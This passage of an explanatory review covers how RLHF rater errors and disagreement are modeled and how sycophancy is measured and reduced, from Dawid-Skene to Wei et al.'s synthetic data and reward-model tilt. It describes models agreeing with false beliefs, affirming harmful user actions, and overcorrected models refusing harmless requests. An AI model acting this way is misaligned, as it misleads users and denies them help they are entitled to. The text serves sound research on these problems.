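Some ratings may not reflect any true preference. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, in which people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. They suggest excluding or downweighting ratings of this kind. A low β also downweights ratings, but the justification here is that the rater had no settled view to recover. Repeating or rewording questions can expose such ratings without an answer key, but it can't expose a stable bias, because a rater who always favors flattery will answer consistently.

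Developers could test the paternalism objection directly with human raters. They could show raters the choices the detector marked as biased, explain the supposed mistake, and ask whether they wanted to change their answers. If raters understood the explanation and still kept their original choice, that would be evidence against the correction, at least on questions of taste or values.

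## Combining several raters and modeling their disagreement

When several people rate the same pair of answers and disagree, either someone has made a mistake or the raters want different things. Developers can use such disagreements to find unreliable ratings without asking a language model to look for biases.

The simplest method is majority voting. If five raters err independently and each is right with probability p, the chance that at least three are right is

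p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)²

If five raters independently answer a yes-or-no question and each has a 70% chance of being right, their majority vote is right 84% of the time. Researchers have also measured a gain from voting in fact-checking. But if each rater has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right 32% of the time.

The formula fails when raters tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are misleading, and each rater gets 95% of the easy ones and 45% of the misleading ones right. Average accuracy is still 70%. A panel of five gets nearly all the easy questions right but only 41% of the misleading ones, which also averages 70%, so voting gains almost nothing. A panel of 101 gets only 16% of the misleading questions right, which lowers its average to 58%.

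### Estimating each rater's error rates

Majority voting also gives a careless rater as much influence as a careful one. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, addressed this problem for patient records, where the recorded answers contain errors and nobody knows the true ones. Their method estimates the true labels and each rater's error rates together:

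1. Guess the true labels, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true and count how often each rater gives each label to items of each kind. These counts give the rater's error rates.
3. Use the error rates to recalculate the probability of each possible true label for every item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Step 3 uses Bayes' rule. The probability that an item's true label is k is proportional to

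(share of items with true label k) × Π (chance that each rater gives the label they gave, if k is true)

where Π means multiplying over all the raters. In step 2, an item that has an 80% chance of being k counts as 0.8 of an item.

Suppose one rater's accuracy is currently estimated at 90% and two others' at 60% each, and both labels are equally common. The first rater prefers answer A, and the other two prefer B. The odds for A are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)² = 4, so A has an 80% chance of being the better answer even though it lost the vote. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), which covers language models as raters, reports that the Dawid-Skene method outperforms majority voting when raters have different patterns of error.

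It may seem odd that anyone can estimate accuracy without knowing a single true answer. The information comes from how often raters agree. Suppose there are two possible labels, and each rater is equally accurate on both. If raters 1 and 2 have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and err independently, they agree on a share a₁₂ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) of the items, which rearranges to

2a₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

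A third rater adds two more equations of this kind, and together they give

(2p₁ − 1)² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1)

If raters 1 and 2 agree on 66% of items, 1 and 3 on 58%, and 2 and 3 on 54%, the right-hand side is 0.64. Its square root is either 0.8 or −0.8, so rater 1 is right either 90% or 10% of the time. In the first case, raters 2 and 3 are right 70% and 60% of the time, and in the second, 30% and 40%. The two solutions fit the agreement rates equally well.

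The full method has the same ambiguity. If every true label is the opposite of what the developers think, and every rater's error rates are reversed to match, the recorded labels are as likely as before. The data can't rule out this reversed solution, just as they can't rule out the negated planner-reward pair in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. With five possible labels, 120 arrangements fit the data equally well. *Bayesian identifiability and misclassification in multinomial data* (Swartz, Haitovsky and colleagues, 2004) removes the ambiguity by assuming that a correct classification is more likely than any particular wrong one. *The Extended Dawid-Skene Model* (2019) makes a similar assumption by starting the search from error rates that make nearly every label correct, so that it settles on a solution near there.

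Another ambiguity arises if each item has only one label. Suppose 60% of the labels say A. Every item might be A, with raters recognizing it 60% of the time, or half the items might be A, with raters recognizing 90% of those and mislabeling 30% of the rest as A. Checking some items against an infallible source would distinguish these cases, but Swartz and colleagues warn that such a source may not exist or may cost too much.

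### How closely each rater follows the rewards

Dawid and Skene's method treats all items with the same true label as equally hard. A later model, GLAD, accounts for differences in difficulty by setting the chance of a correct label at 1/(1 + e^(−rater ability × item easiness)). This has the same form as the Bradley-Terry formula, with ability in place of the rationality parameter β and easiness in place of the reward gap. The corresponding step in RLHF is to give each rater a separate β.

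In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) let β depend on the question as well as the rater, since someone may judge one subject well and another badly. They simulated four raters with different specialties and used their comparisons to train systems on two simulated control tasks. Choosing the rater with the highest β for each comparison, instead of a random one, raised the average final score from 396 to 756 on balancing a pole and from 259 to 890 on walking. The pole-balancing result is noisy, since scores across the five runs had a standard deviation of over 330. The experiment also used the simulated raters' true β values, which are unknown for real people.

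*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) also assumes that each rater's β is known. Before each comparison, its algorithm selects the rater whose answer it calculates would most improve its estimate of the reward. The paper found that the selected rater is often one of the less rational ones, whose mistakes help to reveal the size of a reward gap. A rater with β = 20 would choose the better answer 98% of the time if the gap is 0.2 and practically always if it is 2, while a rater with β = 1 would do so 55% and 88% of the time. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) extends the approach to raters who also differ in cost.

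Barnett and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the true reward as random comparisons accumulate, provided every β is positive and finite. The β values must be positive because raters would make the same choices if the signs of every β and every reward were reversed. Developers who have to learn β from the ratings therefore face the same ambiguity that Dawid and Skene did, and must again assume that raters are mostly right.

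### When raters want different things

Raters may disagree because their needs or values differ, not just because one of them is wrong. The methods so far don't allow for this, because they assume that each comparison has one right answer. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rating but is missing from the reward model's input, including who the rater is, which instructions they followed, and any irrationality in their choice.

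Their main example is a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Its developers ask users whether they want information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income American students pay for college. Suppose 80% of the users have high incomes and lose 1 point of value when the chatbot mentions the grant, while the other 20% gain 10 points. Mentioning it is worth 1.2 points on average, but 80% of users prefer an answer without it, so RLHF trains the chatbot to leave it out.

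If the low-income students gained only 2 points, mentioning the grant would lose 0.4 points on average, but the comparisons would be identical because they record only which answer each student prefers, not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. The ranking is still correct if the hidden factors add the same kind of independent random variation to every answer, as ordinary noise might.

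With more than two answers, the result can also differ from a majority vote. Suppose 60% of users have high incomes and prefer A to B to C, while the other 40% prefer B to C to A:

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: advice on essays | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| B: the same advice, plus a line on the grant | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
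| C: only the grant | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.24 |

An answer's Borda count, named after a voting rule, is the average share of comparisons it wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard preference learning ranks answers by this number when it has unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs. In this example, B gets the highest reward even though 60% of users prefer A to B. Without C, A would get the highest reward.

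Many people would consider B a good compromise, but the Borda count rewards dishonest voting. If the high-income users claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and C's would rise to 50%, leaving A the winner with 60%. The Borda count also gives less weight to extreme preferences than an average of everyone's values would. That hurts the students who badly need the grant, but it limits the influence of a small group with extreme views.

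### Rewards with a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a range of rewards for each answer instead of a single number. In one version of their method, distributional preference learning, each answer has an average reward μ and a standard deviation σ, and

P(rater prefers A) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other version divides the reward scale into fixed levels and estimates a probability for each. In both versions, a wide range means that the answer's value depends heavily on something the reward model can't see. More data would not necessarily narrow it.

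The method was tested on hh-rlhf, where some raters chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. Combining the two sets of comparisons without recording the raters' instructions makes those instructions hidden context. The method detected this, as in the version with an average and a standard deviation, the answer itself explained 89% of the variation in reward for the helpfulness comparisons and 77% for the harmlessness comparisons, but only 53% when the two sets were combined.

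The researchers then used this information to make the reward model more cautious, by scoring each answer near the bottom of its range, at the first percentile. An answer with an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 2 gets a cautious score of −2.7, while one with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3 gets 0.3, so the second answer wins. They tested the reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer:

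| Comparisons used | Scoring method | Prefers the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Picks the more helpful answer to a harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Standard | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | Standard | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both | Average and standard deviation, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Both | Fixed levels, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from the cautious scoring. When the researchers scored each answer by its average instead, the two new models preferred the harmful answer about 30% and 32% of the time, more often than the standard model did. The researchers tested the reward models but did not train chatbots with them.

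A cautious score penalizes any answer that divides raters, whatever the reason. It would penalize both a flattering answer that some raters dislike and a blunt correction that some raters resent. If every rater liked the flattering answer, its ratings would fall in a narrow range and it would not be penalized.

### Correcting for strict and generous raters

Some disagreement comes from the rating scale. One person may give a decent answer 60 out of 100 where another gives 80. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrects for this with a separate formula for each rater:

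score = slope × reward + offset + noise

Raj writes the offset as β, which does not stand for rationality here. A generous rater has a high offset, and a rater who uses the whole scale has a steep slope.

A few ratings aren't enough to estimate these numbers reliably, so the method moves the estimate for each rater toward the average for all raters. The individual estimate gets a weight of τ²/(τ² + V), where τ² measures how much raters really differ and V is the variance of the estimate's error. Suppose a rater seems to score answers 15 points higher than average. If τ² = 100 and V = 50, the weight is two thirds, and the method reduces the estimated difference to 10 points.

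Raj tested the method on 1,394 participants in PRISM, a dataset of chatbot conversations that records who gave each score. Compared with using one slope and offset for everyone, the method reduced the typical error in predicting a person's scores by 8.58%, from 25.5 points to 23.3. Correcting only the offsets reduced it by 7.46%, so most of the gain came from allowing for strict and generous raters. Age, education and politics explained little of the difference between raters. On PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, the error fell by 9.66%.

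The correction made predictions worse for 28.1% of PRISM raters, and it needs at least five ratings per person to be worth using. It pulls estimates for people with few ratings furthest toward the average, which could erase real differences if those people mostly come from underrepresented groups. In another test, on predicting coherence ratings, it more than doubled the error for two of four language models.

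The method almost never changes which answer a rater is expected to prefer, which is its more important limit for correcting biases. Both answers get the same offset, so it cancels when they are compared, and a positive slope preserves their order. If a rater gives flattering answers 20 extra points, those answers keep their advantage after the correction. The predicted winner was right 68.34% of the time both before and after the correction. Raj also used the corrected rewards to relabel comparisons and train new models, which does change the outcome. For one model, this raised accuracy on new raters' comparisons by 12.9 points.

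### Raters who disagree with themselves

Correcting for each rater assumes that the rater uses the scale consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues checked this in the same two datasets by looking for people who had rated nearly the same thing twice. One PRISM participant scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, one rater gave the maximum harm score to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and zero to a reworded version. When two prompts asked for the same thing in different words, 16.7% of raters' paired scores differed by more than 30 points.

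Other parts of the evidence are weaker. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs reported for PRISM, only 65 involved identical responses, so some of the rest may reflect real differences between responses. Ghafouri and colleagues also split the PluriHarms raters into a more consistent and a less consistent half. The more consistent half rated prompts as 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half. The paper's abstract presents this gap as the effect of filtering out inconsistent raters, but if the halves are the same size, dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

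The abstract's figure of 18.6% for flipped majority verdicts is also too high. In simulated panels of five, using only the more consistent raters instead of all raters changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 PluriHarms prompts, and using only the less consistent raters changed it on 11. The 18.6% seems to come from adding the two counts. Removing the less consistent raters changes about 11% of verdicts.

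These results don't show which half of the raters is right. The split depends on how much a rater's scores vary within a theme, such as privacy, compared with how much they vary across randomly chosen prompts. A rater who carefully distinguishes mild from severe requests on one theme could therefore look inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve reward models.

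Repeating some questions gives more direct evidence of unstable ratings and costs little. By one estimate, repeating 5% of the ratings in a 10,000-rating project would add $250 to a $5,000 budget.

### Could stress shift raters together?

The earlier example of stressed raters is based on a hypothesis by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk that people under sustained strain come to prefer answers that validate feelings immediately and unconditionally. Raters might become strained by reading about abuse or self-harm in the conversations they compare, or by moderating disturbing content for the same employer.

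No one has measured such an effect in RLHF. Researchers and journalists have documented psychological strain among content moderators, but there is little direct evidence about people who compare chatbot answers. The correlation between raters in the paper's calculations is also hypothetical. For a group of n raters whose judgments correlate at ρ, the equivalent number of independent raters is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

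With ρ = 0.1, as in the paper's example, adding raters to a group could never raise that number above 10. Hiring raters from several unconnected groups would help more.

If the hypothesis is right, raters' preference for validation should grow as they see more disturbing material, though only companies with detailed work records can check this. Outsiders could test whether the resulting style appears mainly in answers about distress and loneliness, and not in answers to neutral questions. If ratings stayed stable over time after researchers accounted for changes in topic, model and instructions, that would count against the hypothesis.

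### An error that every rater shares

Dawid and Skene's method also assumes that raters err independently once the true label is fixed. If raters share a bias, this assumption fails, and the method can assign high accuracy to the wrong raters. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) describes the model as "a simplified version of reality" that has nevertheless proved very useful.

Suppose three raters each choose the more flattering answer 80% of the time, whether or not it is correct. If the more flattering answer is correct half the time, each rater is right 50% of the time. Any two of them agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of comparisons. Putting 0.68 into the earlier equation gives (2p − 1)² = 0.36, so the estimated accuracy of each rater is 80%, which is actually how often they choose the more flattering answer.

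A fourth rater who is always right would agree with each of the others half the time, just as someone guessing at random would. The method would therefore estimate this rater's accuracy at 50% and give their votes no weight. Adding more raters like the first three would only increase the method's confidence in the flattering answers.

If several raters were accurate, the agreement rates would show two groups. Raters would agree with others in their own group, but with the other group only at chance. Developers would learn that the raters were using two standards, but not which one was accuracy. If every rater preferred flattery, the agreement rates would show only one group.

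Where reference labels exist, checking the raters against them would show which ones are accurate. On 100 comparisons with known answers, the three flattery-prone raters would each get about 50 right instead of the estimated 80, while the fourth would get all 100.

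## Training on synthetic data that separates truth from the user's opinion

Developers who have reference labels can also train the AI system on them directly, without using raters. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) did this in *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models* to make Google's language models less sycophantic. They built questions in which a user states an opinion about a claim, but the opinion is unrelated to whether the claim is true. A model can answer these questions reliably only by judging the claim.

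Wei and colleagues worked with PaLM, a family of models with 8 billion to 540 billion parameters, and with Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned versions. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to copy good answers to many kinds of task, made the models more sycophantic. On questions about politics, philosophy and language research that have no correct answer, the smallest model repeated the user's opinion 26% more often after instruction tuning. Raters' comparisons between outputs can't have caused this increase, because the training didn't use any. The researchers suspect that the instruction data gave the models no way to tell a user's opinions from a user's instructions.

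A second test used 2,500 absurd sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. Every Flan-PaLM model except the smallest rejected nearly all of them when the user gave no opinion. But all the models tended to change their answers to match the user's when the user claimed to be a mathematics professor who agreed with the sum.

### Building the examples

The raw material came from 17 public datasets for classifying text, which already have labels. One of them, for instance, might label "this movie is great" as positive sentiment. Wei and colleagues turned such entries into training examples in four steps:

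1. Pick a labeled entry at random and write a true claim ("this movie is great" is positive sentiment) or a false one (it is not positive sentiment).
2. Invent a user with a random name, age and university, who agrees or disagrees with the claim at random.
3. Ask the model whether it agrees with the claim, and shuffle the order of the two choices.
4. Make "Agree" the target answer if the claim is true and "Disagree" if it is false, whatever the user thinks.

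This is one of their examples:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| User | Daniel Acevedo, 69, a Stanford professor with a linguistics PhD from MIT |
| Claim | "This movie is great" is positive sentiment |
| User's opinion | Disagrees |
| Choices | (A) Agree, (B) Disagree |
| Target answer | (A) |

If Acevedo had agreed with the claim, the target would still be (A). Because the opinions are random, a model that always agreed with the user would be right about half the time, as would one that always disagreed, so training on this data reinforces neither habit.

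Wei and colleagues generated 100,000 candidate examples from a pool of 1.7 million possible entries. They removed the claims that a model could not already judge correctly, mixed the rest with ordinary instruction data at a ratio of 5 to 1, and trained for 1,000 steps. Training took 20 minutes on 64 chips for the smallest model and six hours on 512 chips for the largest. Leaving out the ordinary data made the models worse at rejecting the false sums. When training continued past about 1,000 steps, the models gradually went back to repeating users' opinions.

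### Why the model must already know the answer

To decide which claims to remove, the researchers deleted the user's opinion from each example and asked the model to judge the claim alone. If the model got the claim wrong, they dropped the example from that model's training set.

A model that can't tell whether a claim is true can't predict whether the target answer will agree with the user. Training on such examples may teach it to answer at random whenever a user states an opinion. The 62-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM behaved erratically on false sums that the user endorsed, but rejected almost all of them when a filter removed these examples from its training data.

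But the filter also lets lucky guesses through. Suppose a model knows 60% of the claims and guesses on the rest. It guesses right half the time, so 80% of the examples pass, and a quarter of those are lucky guesses. If it knows only 10% of the claims, 55% pass, and more than four fifths of those are lucky guesses. Wei and colleagues suggest that something like this happened to their smallest model, which began agreeing with the false sums every time.

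The method can therefore stop a model from abandoning an answer it already has, but it can't supply an answer the model lacks. If a model has learned a misconception from its training text, the filter removes the examples that contradict that misconception.

### What improved

The larger models became nearly perfect at rejecting false sums endorsed by the user, although the training examples contained no arithmetic. On the opinion questions, the models became 4.7% to 10.0% less likely to repeat the user's view. The improvement was largest on the questions worded most like the training template. Scores on two general benchmarks changed by −1.6% to +0.6%, no more than they might after additional ordinary training.

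Every sum in the arithmetic test was false, so a model that had learned to disagree with everything would also have scored 100%. Wei and colleagues considered adding correct sums but found that the models could not reliably recognize them even when the user gave no opinion. Blanket disagreement is still unlikely because the training data was balanced.

### Does later training bring sycophancy back?

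This method changes the model's behavior but not the raters, their comparisons or the reward model. If developers then optimize the model against a reward that favors agreement, they push it back toward agreement. Suppose the synthetic data cuts the chance of a flattering answer to 10%. With the reward gap of 0.41 from the earlier example, RLHF would raise that chance to 14% under a strong drift penalty (λ = 1) and to 87% under a weak one (λ = 0.1). Developers could avoid this by training on the synthetic data last.

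A direct test would train a model against sycophancy, then apply ordinary preference training and measure the result. Nobody seems to have published one. The closest evidence comes from Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, who measured sycophancy at each training stage of three small open models. They used three tests:

- **SycEval** measures how often a model gives up a correct answer about mathematics or medicine when the user pushes back.
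- **The opinion questions** are the same three sets that Wei and colleagues used. A score of 50% is neutral.
- **ELEPHANT** measures how often a model validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's framing of a problem.

Higher scores mean more sycophancy:

| Test | Model | Before fine-tuning | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
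| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
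| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 percentage points on average. That is less than the usual account of raters would suggest, but these models were already highly sycophantic before preference training, so the results don't show how it would affect a model that started with a low score. As expected, the preferred answers in all three model families activated an internal pattern associated with sycophancy more strongly than the rejected answers did.

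Sycophancy can also return without raters. The largest jump in OLMo 3's agreement with opinions, 11.7 points, came after preference training, in a stage that rewards answers a program can check. Supervised fine-tuning more than doubled SmolLM3's SycEval score, from 24.5% to 53.4%. Some of the fine-tuning data came from larger AI models that had gone through preference training, so raters may have had an indirect influence that Yang and colleagues could not measure.

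These November 2026 scores are among the newest available, though they cover only small models. More than three years after Wei and colleagues released their code, all three final models still sided with the user on over 90% of the opinion questions where they took a clear position.

### From false claims to flattery and comfort

A model that stops endorsing false claims may still flatter its users. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, compared three behaviors: agreeing with a user who is wrong, agreeing with a user who is right, and praising the user. For each behavior, they averaged a model's internal activations with the behavior present and with it absent, then subtracted the second average from the first to get a direction. Adding a multiple of that direction to the activations while the model runs makes the behavior more common, or less common if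 the multiple is negative.

The three behaviors were largely separate. In a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, pushing along the direction for wrong agreement changed how often the model wrongly agreed by an average of 16.6 percentage points. The larger side effect, on either right agreement or praise, averaged 1.0 point. The behaviors were less separate in a smaller Llama model, where changing praise by 38.8 points came with side effects averaging 7.9 points.

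In the Qwen model's early layers, the directions for right and wrong agreement were almost identical, and they separated only in later layers. A fix that suppresses agreement in general could therefore make a model reject true claims, but one that depends on whether the claim is true could avoid this. Vennemeyer and colleagues changed activations without retraining the models, so their results show that the behaviors can change separately, but not that they will under Wei's method. They also did not test emotional validation. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) tries to split wrong agreement further into subtypes.

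*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used the first version of the ELEPHANT benchmark to test eight models on requests for personal advice. One of the behaviors it measured was emotional validation, which the models offered in 76% of their answers, compared with 22% for people answering the same questions. Gemini 1.5 Flash had the lowest overall score and GPT-4o was among the highest, although an earlier test of factual sycophancy had ranked those two the other way around. A low score on factual sycophancy is therefore a poor guide to how a model will respond to someone asking about a breakup.

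Later versions of *ELEPHANT* covered 11 models and found that they protected the user's self-image 45 percentage points more often than people did. When the researchers presented the same moral conflict from each side, in 48% of cases the models told both parties that they were not wrong. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when those actions involved deception or harm.

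### What automated researchers found

AI agents have run the most extensive search for better versions of Wei's method. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had groups of five agents, each running on Claude Opus 4.8, look for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehavior in small open models. For sycophancy, the agents worked on a Qwen model with 2 billion parameters. Each method had to train it within about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, without copying answers from a stronger model. Of the methods the agents proposed, 98% extended Wei's approach by training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

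The agents tried to improve the model's scores on three tests at once. The first checks whether a user's stated belief changes the model's factual answers. The second checks whether the model's feedback on a piece of writing depends on what the user thinks of it. The third, from ELEPHANT, checks whether the model excuses bad behavior. For each test, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score a method closed. They combined the three results with a geometric mean, which is zero if a method makes no progress on one of the tests.

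They also repeated the search with restrictions on what the agents could use:

| What the agents could use | Gap closed overall | Feedback on writing | Excusing bad behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on public data | 6.0% | 41.0% | 1.5% |
| Fine-tuning on any data, including synthetic | 4.5% | 37.0% | 1.1% |
| The same, plus matching a frozen copy of the model | 18.7% | 61.9% | 12.9% |
| Any method | 26.4% | 67.7% | 33.3% |

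The method in the second row is closest to what Wei and colleagues did. It made feedback on writing much less sycophantic but barely affected judgments of bad behavior, even though the agents were trying to improve both. Each row comes from a single search, so the small difference between the first two rows may be due to chance.

Most of the improvement came from changing what the model learned to match. In ordinary fine-tuning, the model copies one target answer. In the third row, it could also learn to match all the probabilities that a frozen copy of itself assigns to possible answers. For example, the copy can get a question without the user's opinion while the model in training gets the same question with the opinion included. Any difference between their probabilities comes from the opinion, and training reduces that difference. The best method overall also shifted the frozen copy's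 activations away from sycophancy, which gave the model a better example to match.

Judging by the overall score, the best method closed only about 8% of the gap on factual answers, the problem Wei and colleagues started with. A model this small may not know many of the answers, which would also fit the failure of Wei's smallest model. The method did improve results on a test the agents had never seen, in which users press a false assumption over several turns. It also beat the best ideas from experienced human researchers, though the researchers could not revise theirs after seeing results. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

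Data alone may achieve more in a stronger model. In another experiment, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 could create training data but not new training methods. With about 2,400 examples, they brought an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to a score of 65% on an audit of all ten kinds of misbehavior, compared with 72% for the released model. The early version had already received some training on alignment data, and the audit score does not measure sycophancy separately.

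### Overcorrection

A model can score well on many sycophancy tests by becoming harsh. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng and colleagues tried several fixes on 4,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They used the top comment on each post as the reference label. The most effective fix was a line in the prompt asking for direct advice, even if it was critical. With this fix, the eight models on average excused 27% of the people who were in the wrong, down from 44%. But they also blamed 42% of the people who were not, up from 25%, and average accuracy fell from 66% to 65%. These averages include Claude and Gemini at their original scores, because no fix helped them.

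Overall, the prompt made the models more likely to blame people but no better at telling who deserved it. One Llama model went from blaming 38% of blameless people to blaming 77%. GPT-4o's accuracy, however, rose from 72% to 75%.

Chen and colleagues had agents work on all ten kinds of misbehavior at once in a 32-billion-parameter model. The highest-scoring method closed 64.5% of the gap on sycophancy and delusion, but the researchers rejected it because the model had also begun refusing harmless requests. The best method that passed their checks closed 16.7%.

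*FIGS* (2026), another sycophancy benchmark, points out that ELEPHANT counts warmth as a sign of sycophancy. In one experiment, GPT-5.6 Luna wrote deliberately cold replies that passed ELEPHANT, but most failed a separate check for whether a reply validates the user to an appropriate degree. A model trained only to lower its ELEPHANT score could learn to withhold sympathy from people who need it.

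*BASIL* (2025) notes that a user's message may contain real evidence, so a model that changes its answer may be updating rationally. Suppose a model assigns a claim a 60% probability of being true, and a user who is right about such claims 80% of the time says it is false. The odds that the claim is true fall from 1.5 to 1.5 × (0.2/0.8) = 0.375, a probability of about 27%, so the model should now agree with the user.

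Every user in Wei's examples is a professor with a doctorate in linguistics, and every question presents its claim as one about linguistics, yet the users are right only half the time. A model that learned from these examples to ignore the user's opinion might also ignore a real linguist who was correcting its mistake. Wei and colleagues did not test for this.

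## Penalizing agreement in the reward, and the GPT-4o episode of 2025

Training on synthetic data changes the model but not the reward, so later optimization can push the model back toward agreement. Developers can instead correct the reward by subtracting a penalty when an answer agrees with a user's false belief. This combines rater modeling with signal repair. The penalty is based on a claim about how raters err, but developers can apply it without reinterpreting any ratings or working out what the raters value.

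Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that would stop training from making a model more sycophantic. As before, their β is the strength of optimization, not how rational the raters are.

### From biased ratings to a biased model

When raters compare answers that agree with a false belief to answers that correct it, the learned reward follows the average log-odds of their choices, not the majority vote, provided the Bradley-Terry model fits. Suppose they choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where that answer is dangerously wrong. Agreeing answers win 54% of the comparisons, but the average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 = −0.09, so the reward slightly favors correction.

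If the Bradley-Terry model fits poorly, even the log-odds can mislead. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four possible answers where the log-odds favor agreement by 0.32 but the fitted reward favors correction by 0.07. They also prove that a lean toward agreement is sure to carry over to the reward if it exceeds

ε / (δ(1 − δ))

where ε is the reward model's average error in predicting the raters' choices, and all the choice probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. With an average error of two percentage points and probabilities between 10% and 90%, the threshold is 0.22. A lean from 50% to 56%, about the largest effect of any single feature in the hh-rlhf data, is worth 0.24 and would barely pass.

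In the idealized version of RLHF, optimization then weights each answer by e^(βr), where r is its reward. For a prompt that states a false belief, this gives

new odds of agreement = old odds × m₁/m₀

Here m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over the original model's agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average over its correcting answers. Suppose the original model agrees half the time, β = 1, m₁ = 3 and m₀ = 2. The odds of agreement rise from 1 to 1.5, so the trained model agrees 60% of the time. If the original model had agreed only 2% of the time, the same rewards would have raised that to about 3%. Training therefore has little agreement to amplify in a model that sticks to the facts whatever the user thinks.

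When optimization is weak, only the average rewards matter. Strong optimization gives more weight to the highest rewards, which can change whether agreement rises or falls. Suppose every agreeing answer has a reward of 1, while 90% of correcting answers have a reward of 0 and the other 10% are excellent and have a reward of 5. Agreeing answers have the higher average, 1 against 0.5. Starting from 50%, agreement rises to 51% under weak optimization (β = 0.1) but falls to 15% under strong optimization (β = 1), because the model learns to give the excellent corrections. If a few flattering answers had very high rewards instead, strong optimization could increase agreement.

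A reward model can also amplify agreement without further training the model that writes the answers. In best-of-N selection, a model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. If 20% of a model's answers agree with the user, and the reward model ranks them all above any correction, the answer picked from ten will agree 89% of the time.

### How often reward models favor agreement

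Shapira and colleagues measured this tilt in real reward models using questions from benchmarks of trivia and common misconceptions. In some prompts the user suggested an answer, as in "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." In others the user challenged the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure.

A language model wrote 128 answers to each prompt. For 64 of them it was instructed to support the user's view, and for the other 64 to be accurate and to correct any mistake. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons and with between 0.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, then scored every answer.

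The reward favored correction on most prompts. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This proportion was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an answer.

The researchers next sorted the prompts by the direction of the tilt and applied best-of-N selection to answers from a different model. As the theory predicts, the selected answers became more sycophantic as N grew on prompts where the reward favored agreement, and less sycophantic on the others. But the researchers used the same reward model to sort the prompts and select the answers, so the result mainly shows that a tilt measured on one model's answers carries over to another's. In a separate comparison, a model was more sycophantic after RLHF than before.

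The 30–40% figure may partly reflect style. An instruction to support the user probably produces warmer and more confident answers, and reward models may score those qualities higher whether or not the answer is sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this and did not control for length or strength of sentiment. Some prompts also fit the definition of sycophancy poorly. In one, the user asks "What is your favorite color?" and suggests blue, which is not a false belief.

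### The smallest penalty that stops the increase

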